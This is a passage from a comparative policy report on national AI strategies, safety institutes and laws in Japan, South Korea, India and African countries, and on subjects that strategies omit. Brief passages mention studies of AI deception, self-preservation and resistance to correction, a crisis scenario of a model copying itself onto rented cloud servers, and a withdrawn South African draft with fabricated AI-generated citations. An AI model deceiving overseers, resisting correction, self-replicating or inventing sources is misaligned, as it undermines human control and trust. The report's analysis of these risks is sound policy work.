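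South Korea's strategy was the most openly economic of the three. The government hoped AI would create up to 455 trillion won of economic value by 2030. It wanted to "allow first, regulate later", but it also planned an ethics code, a joint response by several ministries to deepfakes and other misuse of AI, and basic legislation for the AI era.

### What the governments wrote later

Japan now revises its strategy about once a year. The cabinet approved the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2025) in December 2025 and a replacement seven months later. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* links the quick revision to advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had raised fears of AI-driven cyberattacks.

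The new version, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026), fits the four codes unevenly:

- **AI reduces a risk.** The government wants organizations to use the most capable models to "accelerate the discovery and correction of vulnerabilities" in their software.
- **AI creates a risk.** It warns of "large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions", unclear responsibility, job losses and autonomous cyberattacks.
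- **Falling behind.** It wants to "avoid excessive dependence on any particular country or company" and admits that Japan's gap with faster-growing countries in AI use and private investment widened.
- **To adoption.** This code is faint. The government encourages a spirit of "trying first" in organizations that might otherwise stick to precedent.

The second code has changed most since 2019. The Japanese government now names specific dangers, assigns ministries to them and sorts them into technical, social and national security risks. It notes that "AI creating AI" has become possible, but treats this as a sign of progress. It does not name loss of control, a significant omission by July 2026 because Japan had signed the Bletchley declaration, which mentions failures of control. The government does plan guardrails, better traceability and information sharing in a crisis, which would all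 help if AI systems escaped control.

Japan's fear of falling behind has also led it to fund a domestic foundation model. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that the government will provide up to 1 trillion yen over five years. A group led by the technology company SoftBank will develop the model to reduce reliance on American and Chinese AI.

South Korean governments have likewise put growth first, despite a change of party. In 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol announced 9.4 trillion won of investment in AI by 2027. When he launched a presidential AI committee that September, he said that copyright and privacy rules should not obstruct innovation, but that the government would protect the values behind them. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, kept the committee, which published a draft action plan in December 2025 covering domestic models, computing power and the spread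 of AI through the economy. The plan proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted works first and pay for them later, which treats copyright as a risk to AI development. Creators' groups opposed the proposal.

India's closest recent equivalent is a set of AI governance guidelines that its IT ministry published in November 2025. One of the seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", and another presents trust as a condition for adoption. The guidelines list loss of control among the risks of AI, along with malicious use, discrimination and threats to national security, although they otherwise argue against heavy regulation. Eight months later, Japan's government left loss of control out of its own document.

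### Three institutes and the summits behind them

| | Japan | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Set up in February 2024 | Opened in November 2024 | Announced in January 2025 |
| Location | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a public laboratory | IndiaAI Mission, with work spread across universities |
| Staff or money | Plan in December 2025 to double the staff | About 30 staff planned at the start | About 205 million rupees for safe and trusted AI |
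| Loss of control in the stated remit | Not named in the 2026 plan | Yes | Not among its first research themes |

The timing of the three countries' safety institutes closely matched that of the international AI summits. Japan set up its institute three months after the Bletchley summit, having led talks on AI among the G7 countries in 2023. South Korea opened its own six months after hosting the Seoul summit, and a week after the international network's first meeting. India's minister for IT announced an institute eleven days before the Paris summit, which India co-chaired. None of the countries' early strategies had proposed a safety institute, though India's had suggested ethics councils at research centers.

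South Korea gave its institute a wider remit than the other two countries gave theirs, covering dangers from AI's technical limits, human misuse and loss of control. An institute that looks only at misuse may never test whether a model deceives its developers or resists correction.

Such tests are hard to interpret. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of deception, self-preservation, autonomous replication and similar behaviors. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", largely because behavior in an artificial test may not carry over to real use. But they covered models only up to mid-2025, and they stressed that weak evidence is a reason to invest in better tests. South Korea included loss of control in its institute's remit before most of this evidence existed.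 The institute planned a staff of about 30 across policy, evaluation and research, so it could probably assign only a few people to the subject.

Of the three countries, India has made the smallest visible commitment to its safety institute. When the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, it set aside about 104 billion rupees over five years, mostly for computing power, start-ups and innovation. Safe and trusted AI received 0.2 percent of that. The first projects covered subjects such as bias, privacy and deepfake detection, which suit a country with many languages and many new internet users but have little to do with frontier AI.

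Japan's plans for its AI safety institute have become more ambitious. In their 2024 description of the first institutes, Araujo and colleagues listed the funding for Japan's as unclear. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported a plan to double its staff. Japan's second basic plan calls for technical specialists, regular evaluation of frontier models for threats to national security, and a way to pass the results to the ministries that write the rules.

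### Cooperation, duties and guidelines

Japan's law to promote AI, which parliament passed in May 2025, requires companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no fines for those that don't. Article 16 lets the government study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then offer guidance or advice. This can influence a company that values its reputation in Japan. In January 2026, for instance, the government asked the company X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualized images of real people. A company that refused such a request would face no penalty under the AI law, though other laws might apply.

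Japan's government now seems to doubt that cooperation is enough. In July 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters* (Japan's Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced a review of the AI law and related rules so that the state could evaluate high-performance AI. *Government AI Panel Presents Draft Vision for 2030* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026) reports that working groups will discuss amendments. The newspaper expects that measures to strengthen governance will take shape after the new year. A power to examine models would go further than any power the British institute has.

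Japan is also changing older laws. A 2026 amendment to its privacy law lets organizations share personal data with others without consent if the data is used only for AI development or similar work that counts as compiling statistics. Anyone who breaks these conditions faces penalties. A reader who looked only at the AI law would miss both the looser consent rule and the penalties that enforce its limits.

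South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It has three main groups of duties:

- **Transparency.** Providers must tell users when a service relies on high-impact or generative AI, and must label generated content. Realistic fakes need a clear notice.
- **High-impact AI.** Companies must manage risks, arrange human oversight, keep records and, where possible, explain results. The category covers uses such as medical devices, hiring, loans, energy and criminal investigations with biometric data.
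- **Very large models.** Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and set up a system for responding to safety incidents.

The Korean law's duties most closely related to loss of control apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order, that also meet other conditions. When the law took effect, officials said that no existing model met all the conditions, so these duties initially applied to no one. Larger models released since then may qualify.

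Enforcement is also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a large developer, and the government promised to impose no fines for at least the first year. The law's main effect in 2026 has probably been to make companies write procedures and label content, and to make large foreign providers appoint a representative in South Korea. It also gives the safety institute a legal basis, which the American institute lacks.

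*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that regulators should first make it easier to discover and study AI risks, because waiting for strong evidence can prevent anyone from gathering it. The paper compares South Korea with six other jurisdictions and finds that all seven could do substantially more to adopt such policies. South Korea's reporting duties for very large models are a step in this direction only if the threshold covers the models that matter.

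India's guidelines are based on the view that existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumers can deal with most harm from AI. The IT ministry did not rule out new legislation, but saw no need for a separate AI law yet. India does have some binding rules on AI. In February 2026 the ministry amended its rules for online platforms to require labels on realistic AI-generated content and to cut the deadline for removing unlawful material to three hours. That deadline is stricter than any in South Korea's general AI law.

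### Why South Korea legislated

Summit diplomacy explains why these countries set up safety institutes much better than it explains their AI laws. South Korea hosted a summit and seven months later passed an AI law that includes fines, but India also hosted one and still has no AI law. Japan's leadership in the G7 produced voluntary international guidance and then a domestic law that takes the same cooperative approach.

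Domestic industry doesn't clearly distinguish the three countries either. South Korea and Japan both have large technology companies, and both pay for domestic models to reduce their dependence on foreign ones. Having its own developers doesn't necessarily lead a government to avoid regulation, since South Korea's companies could also gain from one national law, especially if the alternative was several stricter ones. The AI Basic Act contains extensive support for industry, including for data centers and training data, which made it easier for people who wanted growth and people who wanted protection to vote for the same text. In December 2024, during the political crisis that followed Yoon's declaration of martial law, 260 of the 264 members present voted for it.

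Public scandals are the most obvious possible explanation for the turn to safety institutes. In January 2021 users of Iruda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a young woman, got it to make hateful remarks about minorities. Its developer had trained it on people's private messages. In August 2024 journalists and victims exposed chat groups that shared sexual deepfakes of students, teachers and soldiers. Police arrested 682 people over such images that year, about four in five of them teenagers.

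But South Korea could address both problems through other laws. The privacy regulator fined Iruda's developer 103 million won under existing law, more than three times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act. After the deepfake scandal, parliament made possessing or watching sexual deepfakes a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. It passed that change on September 26, 2024, the day Yoon launched his AI committee and three months before the vote on the AI Basic Act.

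The timing also suggests that deepfakes were not the main cause of South Korea's AI law. Members of parliament had been introducing AI bills since 2020, and a subcommittee approved a combined version in February 2023. That version lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in May 2024, before the deepfake scandal broke. The scandal probably added urgency and made the labeling duty easier to defend.

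Existing law explains more about Japan and India than about South Korea. The Japanese and Indian governments thought that privacy, copyright, consumer and sector laws already covered most harms, and they amended such laws when they saw a gap. South Korea had similar laws, including a strong privacy regulator, so existing law alone cannot explain why it took a different path. It differed because its politicians also wanted a framework law that would promote AI, organize the government's work on it and set some basic duties. Once they had started on that law, adding duties to it was easier than passing a separate regulatory law would have been.

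### What the early texts could have told a reader

Of the three early strategies, NITI Aayog's for India discussed harm from AI most fully, covering bias, privacy and opaque decisions, so a reader would probably have expected India to be the most likely to regulate. Japan's strategy expressed the most fear of falling behind. South Korea shared that fear, but of the two countries' AI laws, only South Korea's includes fines.

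The proposed remedies were a better guide to how each government viewed risk. NITI Aayog's safe harbours and negligence test suggest that India's government wanted to limit companies' liability. Japan's council listed the "immediate removal of institutional and policy obstacles" among the government's tasks and relied on principles to address ethics. Of the three governments, only South Korea's planned basic legislation for the AI era, which it wanted to include measures against harmful side effects.

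Even this clue was weak in 2019, because the same South Korean strategy promised to allow new products first and regulate later, and basic legislation might have meant a statement of principles without any duties. A careful reader could reasonably have guessed that South Korea would pass some kind of AI law before India did, but nothing in the text indicated that the law would cover very large models or that an institute would study loss of control.

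## African strategies: development first, safety unevenly

Most African governments with a national AI strategy wrote it after Japan, South Korea and India wrote theirs. They therefore knew more about the dangers of AI, but they had less money, electricity and computing power. Kenya became the 16th African country with a strategy when it launched its own in 2025, according to *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* by CIPIT, a research center at Strathmore University in Nairobi. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) compares how African governments write and speak about AI, and finds that all of them promote it as a tool of development, while their attention to safety varies a great deal.

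### Speeches and strategies compared

Iluobe and Selvan collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026. These came from ten governments and the African Union (AU), the organization of African states. They also collected strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the AU. They decided against a topic model because the statements were too few and differed too much in length, genre and language. Instead, they read each document in full and coded the strategies on four dimensions:

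- **Tone.** A strategy can be enthusiastic, instrumental (AI is a tool that needs managing) or cautious.
- **Development emphasis.** This is how strongly a government presents AI as a way to transform the economy and public services.
- **Safety.** This is how prominent ethics, governance and risk are.
- **Framework depth.** This is how specific the plans for implementation, monitoring and enforcement are.

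The speeches and statements were analysed using three categories. "Development champions" talk mainly about growth, "governance advocates" give more weight to ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers" combine the two.

| Country or body | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | Speech category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Cautious | High | High | Governance advocate |
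| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
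| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Egypt, Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | None coded | None coded |
| Benin, Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | None coded | None coded |
| Uganda | None coded | None coded | Low | Development champion |

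All fourteen strategies rate high on development emphasis, and all except Mauritania's rate "substantive" on framework depth, so these two dimensions hardly distinguish the countries. Nigeria linked AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy and Rwanda wanted to be a hub for the continent, but governments with much less digital capacity, such as Benin's and Mauritania's, wrote in similar terms.

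The safety ratings vary more, and they also differ between a government's strategy and its leaders' speeches. Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia are rated lower for their speeches than for their strategies, and only South Africa is rated higher. The gap is widest for Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI", which belongs under "falling behind".

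That gap probably explains why the text and the table seem to disagree. In the text, Iluobe and Selvan group Ethiopia with countries that care much more about adoption than governance, although they rated its strategy medium-high on safety. They also call Nigeria "intermediate", although its strategy has one of the two highest ratings. The groups in the text are almost the same as the three speech categories, so Iluobe and Selvan seem to have relied on the speeches without saying so.

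The ratings have other weaknesses. Iluobe and Selvan do not state how many people coded the documents, and they report no measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa. The 35 statements come to about three per government, which is very little evidence for a label like "development champion". Iluobe and Selvan mention twelve countries' strategies in the introduction but thirteen in the description of the method. They do not list the documents, so readers cannot tell whether they rated Nigeria's draft strategy of 2024 or the final version of 2025. A second reader would probably agree that Morocco's government wrote more about safety than Benin's, but might not agree that Ghana and South Africa belong one step apart.

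### Proximate and structural safety

Iluobe and Selvan distinguish between proximate and structural AI safety. Proximate safety is about near-term harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, biased decisions, surveillance and cybercrime. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions. Governments can deal with some of these harms through their own laws. Politicians also notice these harms easily because deepfakes often target them.

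Structural safety is about longer-term dangers that may grow as AI becomes more capable. A few states or companies might gain too much power, democratic accountability and human oversight might weaken, or advanced systems might pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. These dangers cross borders, so a national parliament cannot deal with them alone. Iluobe and Selvan add that proximate harms can make structural ones worse, because widespread disinformation makes it harder for the public to hold anyone to account.

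The distinction builds on a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who separated accidents and misuse from the ways AI changes incentives and power. Iluobe and Selvan's categories are less tidy. They put AI systems with harmful goals under structural safety, which the older scheme would treat as closer to accidents. They also count dependence on foreign technology as structural, although they write that it is building up now.

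Iluobe and Selvan's results are also harder to compare with other studies because dependence can be classified differently. Under the four codes, a warning about reliance on foreign suppliers counts as "falling behind", but Iluobe and Selvan would treat it as a sign of concern about safety. A government that worried only about foreign suppliers could therefore look attentive to structural risk in one study and eager for more AI in another.

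Where African governments discuss safety, they focus overwhelmingly on immediate harms, especially disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan first write that structural concerns receive "little attention", but write in their conclusion that governments seem to give them "no attention at all". The strategies support only the first claim.

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which many national strategies match closely, lists gender inequality, job losses, unequal access to AI and intellectual property under the heading "Structural Risks". These are mostly not what Iluobe and Selvan mean by "structural". Under a different heading, though, the AU warns that AI developed outside Africa "may undermine national sovereignty". It also describes a danger that is structural by almost any definition, in which a military AI system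 wrongly predicts a conflict and each side then treats the other's preparations as a reason to prepare further. The AU planned an expert group on AI, peace and security, a center of excellence on AI safety and security, and an annual conference on the subject.

### A passage from Kenya and one from Nigeria

Iluobe and Selvan single out Kenya and Nigeria for their attention to risk. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) lists eight concerns, which the government attributes to its citizens after interviews, town hall meetings and an online survey. One is "data colonialism and extractive practices by big tech companies". Data colonialism usually means that foreign companies collect data in poorer countries and keep most of the profit and control. Iluobe and Selvan also find "platform power" in the Kenyan strategy, which is probably their own name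 for this concern about large technology companies.

In the same passage, the government mentions misuse of data, unauthorized access and "a lack of control over personal information". Kenyans would suffer these harms directly, so the code is "AI creates a risk". The passage also fits both of Iluobe and Selvan's categories, because a privacy violation is a proximate harm and the power of foreign companies is a structural one.

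In a related passage, the government wants to protect Kenya from the "negative impacts of externally developed AI solutions". Its remedy is more AI, built at home with local data and talent. This passage gets a different code, "falling behind", because the danger it describes is reliance on others.

Nigeria's strategy is harder to judge. The communications ministry's draft, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (FMCIDE, 2024), has a chapter on risk. It lists 25 risk factors in four groups (economic, ethical, societal, and those of the AI model itself) and rates each for probability and impact. The list includes "concentration of power", "goal alignment risk", "AI arms race" and "existential risks", so Nigerian officials knew about structural dangers. But these four are brief entries on a list that also includes the difficulty of calculating a return on investment, and the chapter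 has no plan for dealing with any of them.

The ministry did write plans for six other risks, which it rated by how likely they were and how much they could harm "the strategy's success". Five of them are a shortage of money, a shortage of skilled workers, data breaches, slow adoption by companies and rapid technological change. The sixth is the only one that the ministry rated "extreme":

> Public distrust in AI due to ethical issues like bias and privacy violations.

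The code "to adoption" fits the distrust better than "AI creates a risk". Although harm from AI causes the distrust, the ministry was assessing the damage to its strategy, and elsewhere in the draft it warned that biased systems could lead to "decreased adoption". The planned remedies fit both codes, because ethics principles and clear regulation could protect people, while campaigns "to promote trust in AI" would mainly get more people to use it.

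A strategy can therefore get a high safety rating for including a formal risk assessment, even if the most serious risk it lists is that people will refuse the technology. The final version of September 2025 may differ in detail, but according to the OECD's summary, the government still wants an independent regulator and a national framework for managing economic, ethical, societal and technical risks.

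### Is safety a luxury?

One defense of these governments is that they are setting sensible priorities, because AI safety is like a luxury good that people buy only after meeting their basic needs. The Kenyan strategy cites a World Bank estimate that a third of Africa's population lived in extreme poverty in 2023. Nigeria spends about 0.2 percent of its economic output on research and development, compared with a world average of 2.2 percent. A ministry with few AI specialists might well do more good by having them work on crop diseases than on the goals of future AI systems.

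Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who goes further and argues that Africa "should not even talk about AI" when it lacks access to electricity. His is an argument against spending on AI in general, so it cannot justify a government that pays for data centers and then says it is too poor to check whether the systems running in them are safe.

Iluobe and Selvan answer the luxury argument in two ways. They point out that disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already happening in Africa, so governments would not be spending money on distant dangers. They also argue that early choices are hard to reverse, because changing suppliers and standards becomes expensive once a country has built its infrastructure and public services around them.

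Their point about present harms is right, but it mostly supports work on proximate safety, which African governments already discuss. The case for more attention to structural safety depends on the argument about early choices. That argument is strong for decisions a government controls, such as which company stores its health records, but weaker for the behavior of frontier models, which African governments can do little about on their own. Sending people to international meetings and sharing one testing center across the continent would be cheap ways to gain some influence, and the AU's planned center could serve as the testing center.

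Others see dependence on foreign suppliers as the main risk. All three documents contain some version of this view. The Nigerian ministry, for instance, contrasted AI developed at home with "externally imposed models" and hoped that a Nigerian strategy would help in "rebalancing power structures". Evidence of dependence is plentiful. Iluobe and Selvan cite an estimate that Africa accounts for less than 0.5 percent of the world's production of machine learning and large language models. The ministry cited a UNESCO report that 80 percent of the investment in Nigeria's 101 technology hubs came from abroad.

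The weakness of this view is that a Nigerian or Kenyan company can also build a biased lending system, and a government can misuse surveillance software written by its own citizens. Local ownership changes who can correct a system but does not ensure that they will. Building AI at home also costs far more than testing imported products.

People who worry mainly about dependence on foreign AI and people who worry mainly about harm both have reason to want African testers. Iluobe and Selvan cite research by Ireri and colleagues, who found that safety evaluations designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, partly because of the many languages spoken there. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Hausa, and a foreign institute may never test for this.

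Foreign influence may also affect the strategies themselves. Iluobe and Selvan argue that large technology companies help set governments' priorities. NITDA's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), the final Nigerian version, lists 151 contributors, of whom 22 worked for Google, Meta, Microsoft, Huawei or Amazon. This fits their argument but is far from proving it, especially as Nigeria has one of the two highest safety ratings. Germany, the EU, Canada and the United Kingdom also supported the work on Kenya's strategy, which nevertheless contains the complaint about data colonialism.

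### Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa since their strategies

Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. It joined four months before the date on its AI strategy, so the strategy cannot have led to its membership. The milestones in the strategy's summary are a national AI policy, research hubs, pilot projects and a system for tracking progress, but not a body to test AI models. Morocco's government emphasizes the dangers of advanced AI more than any other in Iluobe and Selvan's study, but the country does not belong to the network.

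Nigeria had not passed a separate AI law by August 2026, according to Buza and Taha (2026), though general laws and some sector rules apply to AI. Proposals to regulate AI predate the strategy. *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes bills from 2021 onward that legislators combined in December 2024. A bill on the National Assembly's website would allow enforcement orders and require annual reports on the impact of AI systems. African Arguments' *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* argues that a regulator would not be enough, because public bodies also need staff who can test a system and are not fooled by "a cleverly designed dashboard".

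South Africa came closest to proposing a full set of safety institutions. The government's draft policy, published for comment on April 10, 2026, included a national AI safety institute, a regulator with audit powers, an ombudsperson for people challenging AI decisions, and a fund to compensate victims when nobody is clearly liable. Two weeks later, the news site News24 reported that several academic journals cited in the draft were "completely fictitious", according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

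The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on April 26. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that the department had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He said this had damaged the draft's credibility and proved the need for "vigilant human oversight" of AI. The episode delayed the plan for an institute that might have studied structural harms as well as proximate harms like this one.

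The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that in September Malatsi promised a new draft by March. Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that the cabinet will not approve that draft for public comment before March 2027.

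## What strategies leave unmentioned

Governments nearly always write about research and ethics in their national AI strategies. They write much less often about human rights, national security or public consultation, and hardly ever mention several of the gravest dangers of AI. Omitted subjects are harder to study because researchers usually build their categories from what they find in the documents.

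### What 74 strategies have in common

Faveri and Bhasin made the widest count, covering 74 national strategies and three regional ones, from the EU, the AU and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They had found strategies from 95 countries but excluded documents that they could not obtain or that were not in English. They kept every version of an updated strategy, so some countries count more than once. They recorded whether each document contained certain goals, approaches (ways of reaching the goals) and principles.

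| Item | Type | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | Principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | Goal | 59 |
| Human dignity; diversity and inclusion | Principles | Fewer than 35 each |
| Public consultation; legislation and regulation | Approaches | Fewer than 30 each |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
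| National security, law and order | Goal | 15 |

Nearly all the governments endorse ethical AI, perhaps because this commits them to very little. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without matching commitments. Their yes-or-no codes don't measure how common this is, since one sentence about ethics counts as much as a chapter with a budget. The low number for human rights should also be read with care, because it covers only governments that made rights a goal. A separate code, under ethical use, covers those that treat rights as a principle to uphold.

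African strategies follow their regional model most closely. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with few AI specialists use the African Union's strategy as a template. If so, a subject the template omits may also be missing from several national strategies. EU members share the European Commission's economic aims, but they write less than the Commission does about diversity and inclusion, and more about human rights and national security. The Nordic-Baltic governments have more values in common than plans.

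Faveri and Bhasin write that they excluded 11 strategies because of language, but they mark 20 countries as non-English in their own list. These include Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay, so the counts are a poor guide to Latin America.

### A codebook without catastrophic risk

Faveri and Bhasin could not have detected whether governments wrote about catastrophic risk, because none of their codes was specific to it. They created codes for patterns they noticed while reading the strategies, and the closest are "Ensure Safety and Security", "Safe and Responsible AI" and "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks". The last would cover both the British government's 2021 passage on non-aligned AGI and a sentence about a biased hiring tool.

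The codebook also has no code for loss of control, concentrated power, autonomous weapons or the energy that AI consumes. The code "Mentions Sustainability" does not distinguish a government that wants AI to save electricity from one that worries about how much AI will use. The results therefore don't show how many, if any, of the 74 strategies mention catastrophe.

This is not a criticism of the study's main purpose, which was to test whether strategies are becoming more alike. Faveri and Bhasin propose adding safety frameworks to a future codebook, which would help if the new codes distinguish between kinds of danger.

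### Looking for AGI in eleven countries

In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) checked whether official documents from Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU addressed AGI, and found that none did. They suggest that lawmakers may believe existing laws are adequate, or may believe special laws will become necessary only once somebody has built AGI.

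They also counted ten keywords as a share of all the words in each country's documents. "Risk" made up 0.89 percent of the Australian text and 0.74 percent of the British, but only about 0.05 percent of the Norwegian and Chinese. The word's share was about 17 times as high in the Australian documents as in the Norwegian ones, though this may not reflect an equal difference in how concerned the two governments are about risk.

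That comparison fails because it uses different kinds of documents. The Australian ones are a voluntary safety standard and a proposal for mandatory safeguards, both entirely about risk, while the Norwegian one is a national AI strategy from 2020. For China, Koundouri and colleagues used binding rules instead of the 2017 plan. For the United States, they used two budget office memos on how federal agencies should use and buy AI, and for India they included an information technology law from 2000. There is little reason to expect a purchasing memo or a law that old to mention AGI.

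The sample also affects the finding about AGI. Its British documents are the 2025 action plan and a House of Lords bill. It omits the 2021 strategy, which did warn about AGI. The finding therefore shows only that AGI was absent from a mixed set of laws, guidance and strategies in early 2025. This is some evidence that governments rarely discussed AGI, but it does not establish that national AI strategies ignored it.

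Koundouri and colleagues are hopeful because academic papers on AI law are increasing faster than papers on AGI. This seems optimistic, since legislators would still have to read the papers and act on them.

### Whom governments consulted

A government is more likely to overlook a subject if outsiders have had no chance to raise it. *Missing Persons* (Aaronson and Zable, 2023), a study for the Canadian think tank CIGI, examined whether 68 countries and the EU had consulted citizens about their AI strategies. By October 2022, 43 of the 69 had a strategy. Eighteen had tried to involve the public, and 13 had issued an open invitation to comment. Only Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay showed how comments had affected the text, and Germany had consulted only organizations.

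Many of the consultations came late or reached few people. India, Indonesia, Jordan and Peru asked for comments after releasing their finished strategies. The average comment period was about a month, and in some countries it was two weeks. The United States received 46 responses to one revision of its strategy, and Norway received 51. Based on Aaronson and Zable's percentages, about four of the American responses and two of the Norwegian ones came from individuals without an affiliation. The rest came mostly from companies, professional associations, universities and public bodies.

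Chile did best at involving the public in its strategy. It started with experts, then held regional roundtables and a public consultation, which led it to add new objectives, including one on regulating personal data. But Aaronson and Zable found no country that developed its strategy in real collaboration with citizens.

The sample is not representative of the world and predates ChatGPT. It still makes one cause of omissions more plausible, which is that people who build or sell AI have less reason than others to bring up its downsides. But wider consultation does not reliably prevent omissions. Kenya's government included data colonialism in its strategy after Kenyans raised it, while Canada's government consulted widely and still left out loss of control.

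### Three possible excuses

A subject can meet the test for an omission and still have been left out for an innocent reason. The government may have dealt with it elsewhere, written the strategy too early to know about it, or judged that it mattered little at home. Timing is often a fair explanation, since 51 of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded date from 2022 or earlier.

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) helps to test the claim that other documents cover what national strategies leave out. It assessed what governments in 135 countries did between November 2023 and September 2025. It counted laws and policies as well as strategies, so a low figure for a subject means that most countries also lack a companion AI document covering it, though a general law might still apply. The table pairs subjects that governments often cover with related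 protections that they cover less often.

| Common subject | Countries with a framework | Related protection | Countries with a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency of AI systems | 58% | Disclosure of the government's own systems | 18% |
| Retraining workers | 53% | Labor protections | 29% |
| Teaching people about AI | 53% | Children's rights | 41% |

### Loss of control

Computer scientists since Alan Turing have worried that people might lose control of advanced machines. But according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), experts broadly agreed at the time that existing general-purpose systems were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of this kind. Omitting the subject was therefore defensible in most early strategies, such as those from 2019, although the British government gave it a few sentences in 2021.

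The excuse is much weaker for Canada and Japan, which left loss of control out of documents they published in the summer of 2026, after India had mentioned it even in its light-touch guidelines. Canada and Japan could point to their safety institutes, but a government can have an institute that studies a danger and still lack a plan for responding to it.

Emergency plans may also leave out new and highly uncertain dangers from AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks that officials expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years. The assessment also treats AI as a chronic influence on other risks, not as a possible emergency in itself.

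A small country that trains no frontier models and cannot affect how others do may still need to plan for losing control of one. Mengesha and colleagues describe a case in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Any country with data centers would need to know who would detect this, which agency would be in charge, and whether anyone had the legal power to shut the machines down. In a pilot exercise, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities and found that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them, with no substitute for any. They do not put much weight on these numbers, since they rated only a fifth of the capabilities on their list and each one at most twice.

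Uuk and colleagues argue for keeping misuse and loss of control apart, because the two need different measures. Checking customers' identities may stop a criminal from using a model, but does nothing about a model that resists correction. Passages about terrorists and hackers therefore don't cover loss of control, though some governments may think they do. Leaving loss of control out of a strategy after about 2024 looks more like neglect than good timing, even for governments that consider the danger unlikely.

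### Concentration of power

Governments write about concentrated power mostly when foreigners hold it, as in the Canadian and Kenyan strategies. They discuss the power that AI might give to domestic companies, or to governments themselves, much less often. African strategies give such structural dangers little attention, and few governments elsewhere have given them more.

Competition law, the obvious companion to a national AI strategy, can block a merger or punish a company for abusing its market position. But it was not designed to deal with a small group that gains political power because AI can do the work of officials, soldiers or employees who might have refused to cooperate.

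Mengesha and colleagues include concentration of power among the four most severe classes of AI threat, alongside loss of control, biological attacks and cyberattacks. In one of their scenarios for it, none of the capabilities they had rated was indispensable. They suggest that their list of capabilities may be incomplete, or that an emergency response may not be able to solve the problem. If power concentrates slowly, its absence from crisis plans is understandable, but it then belongs in a long-term strategy. Governments may also have a motive for leaving it out, since a minister who wants the state to lead in AI has little reason to warn that AI could give the state too much power.

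### Governments' misuse of AI

Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that governments in 35 of the 135 countries had used AI in ways that seriously threaten human rights, the rule of law or democracy. More than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places. Because the danger is already present in those countries, their recent strategies can't be excused for omitting it on the grounds that they were written too early or that it isn't relevant domestically.

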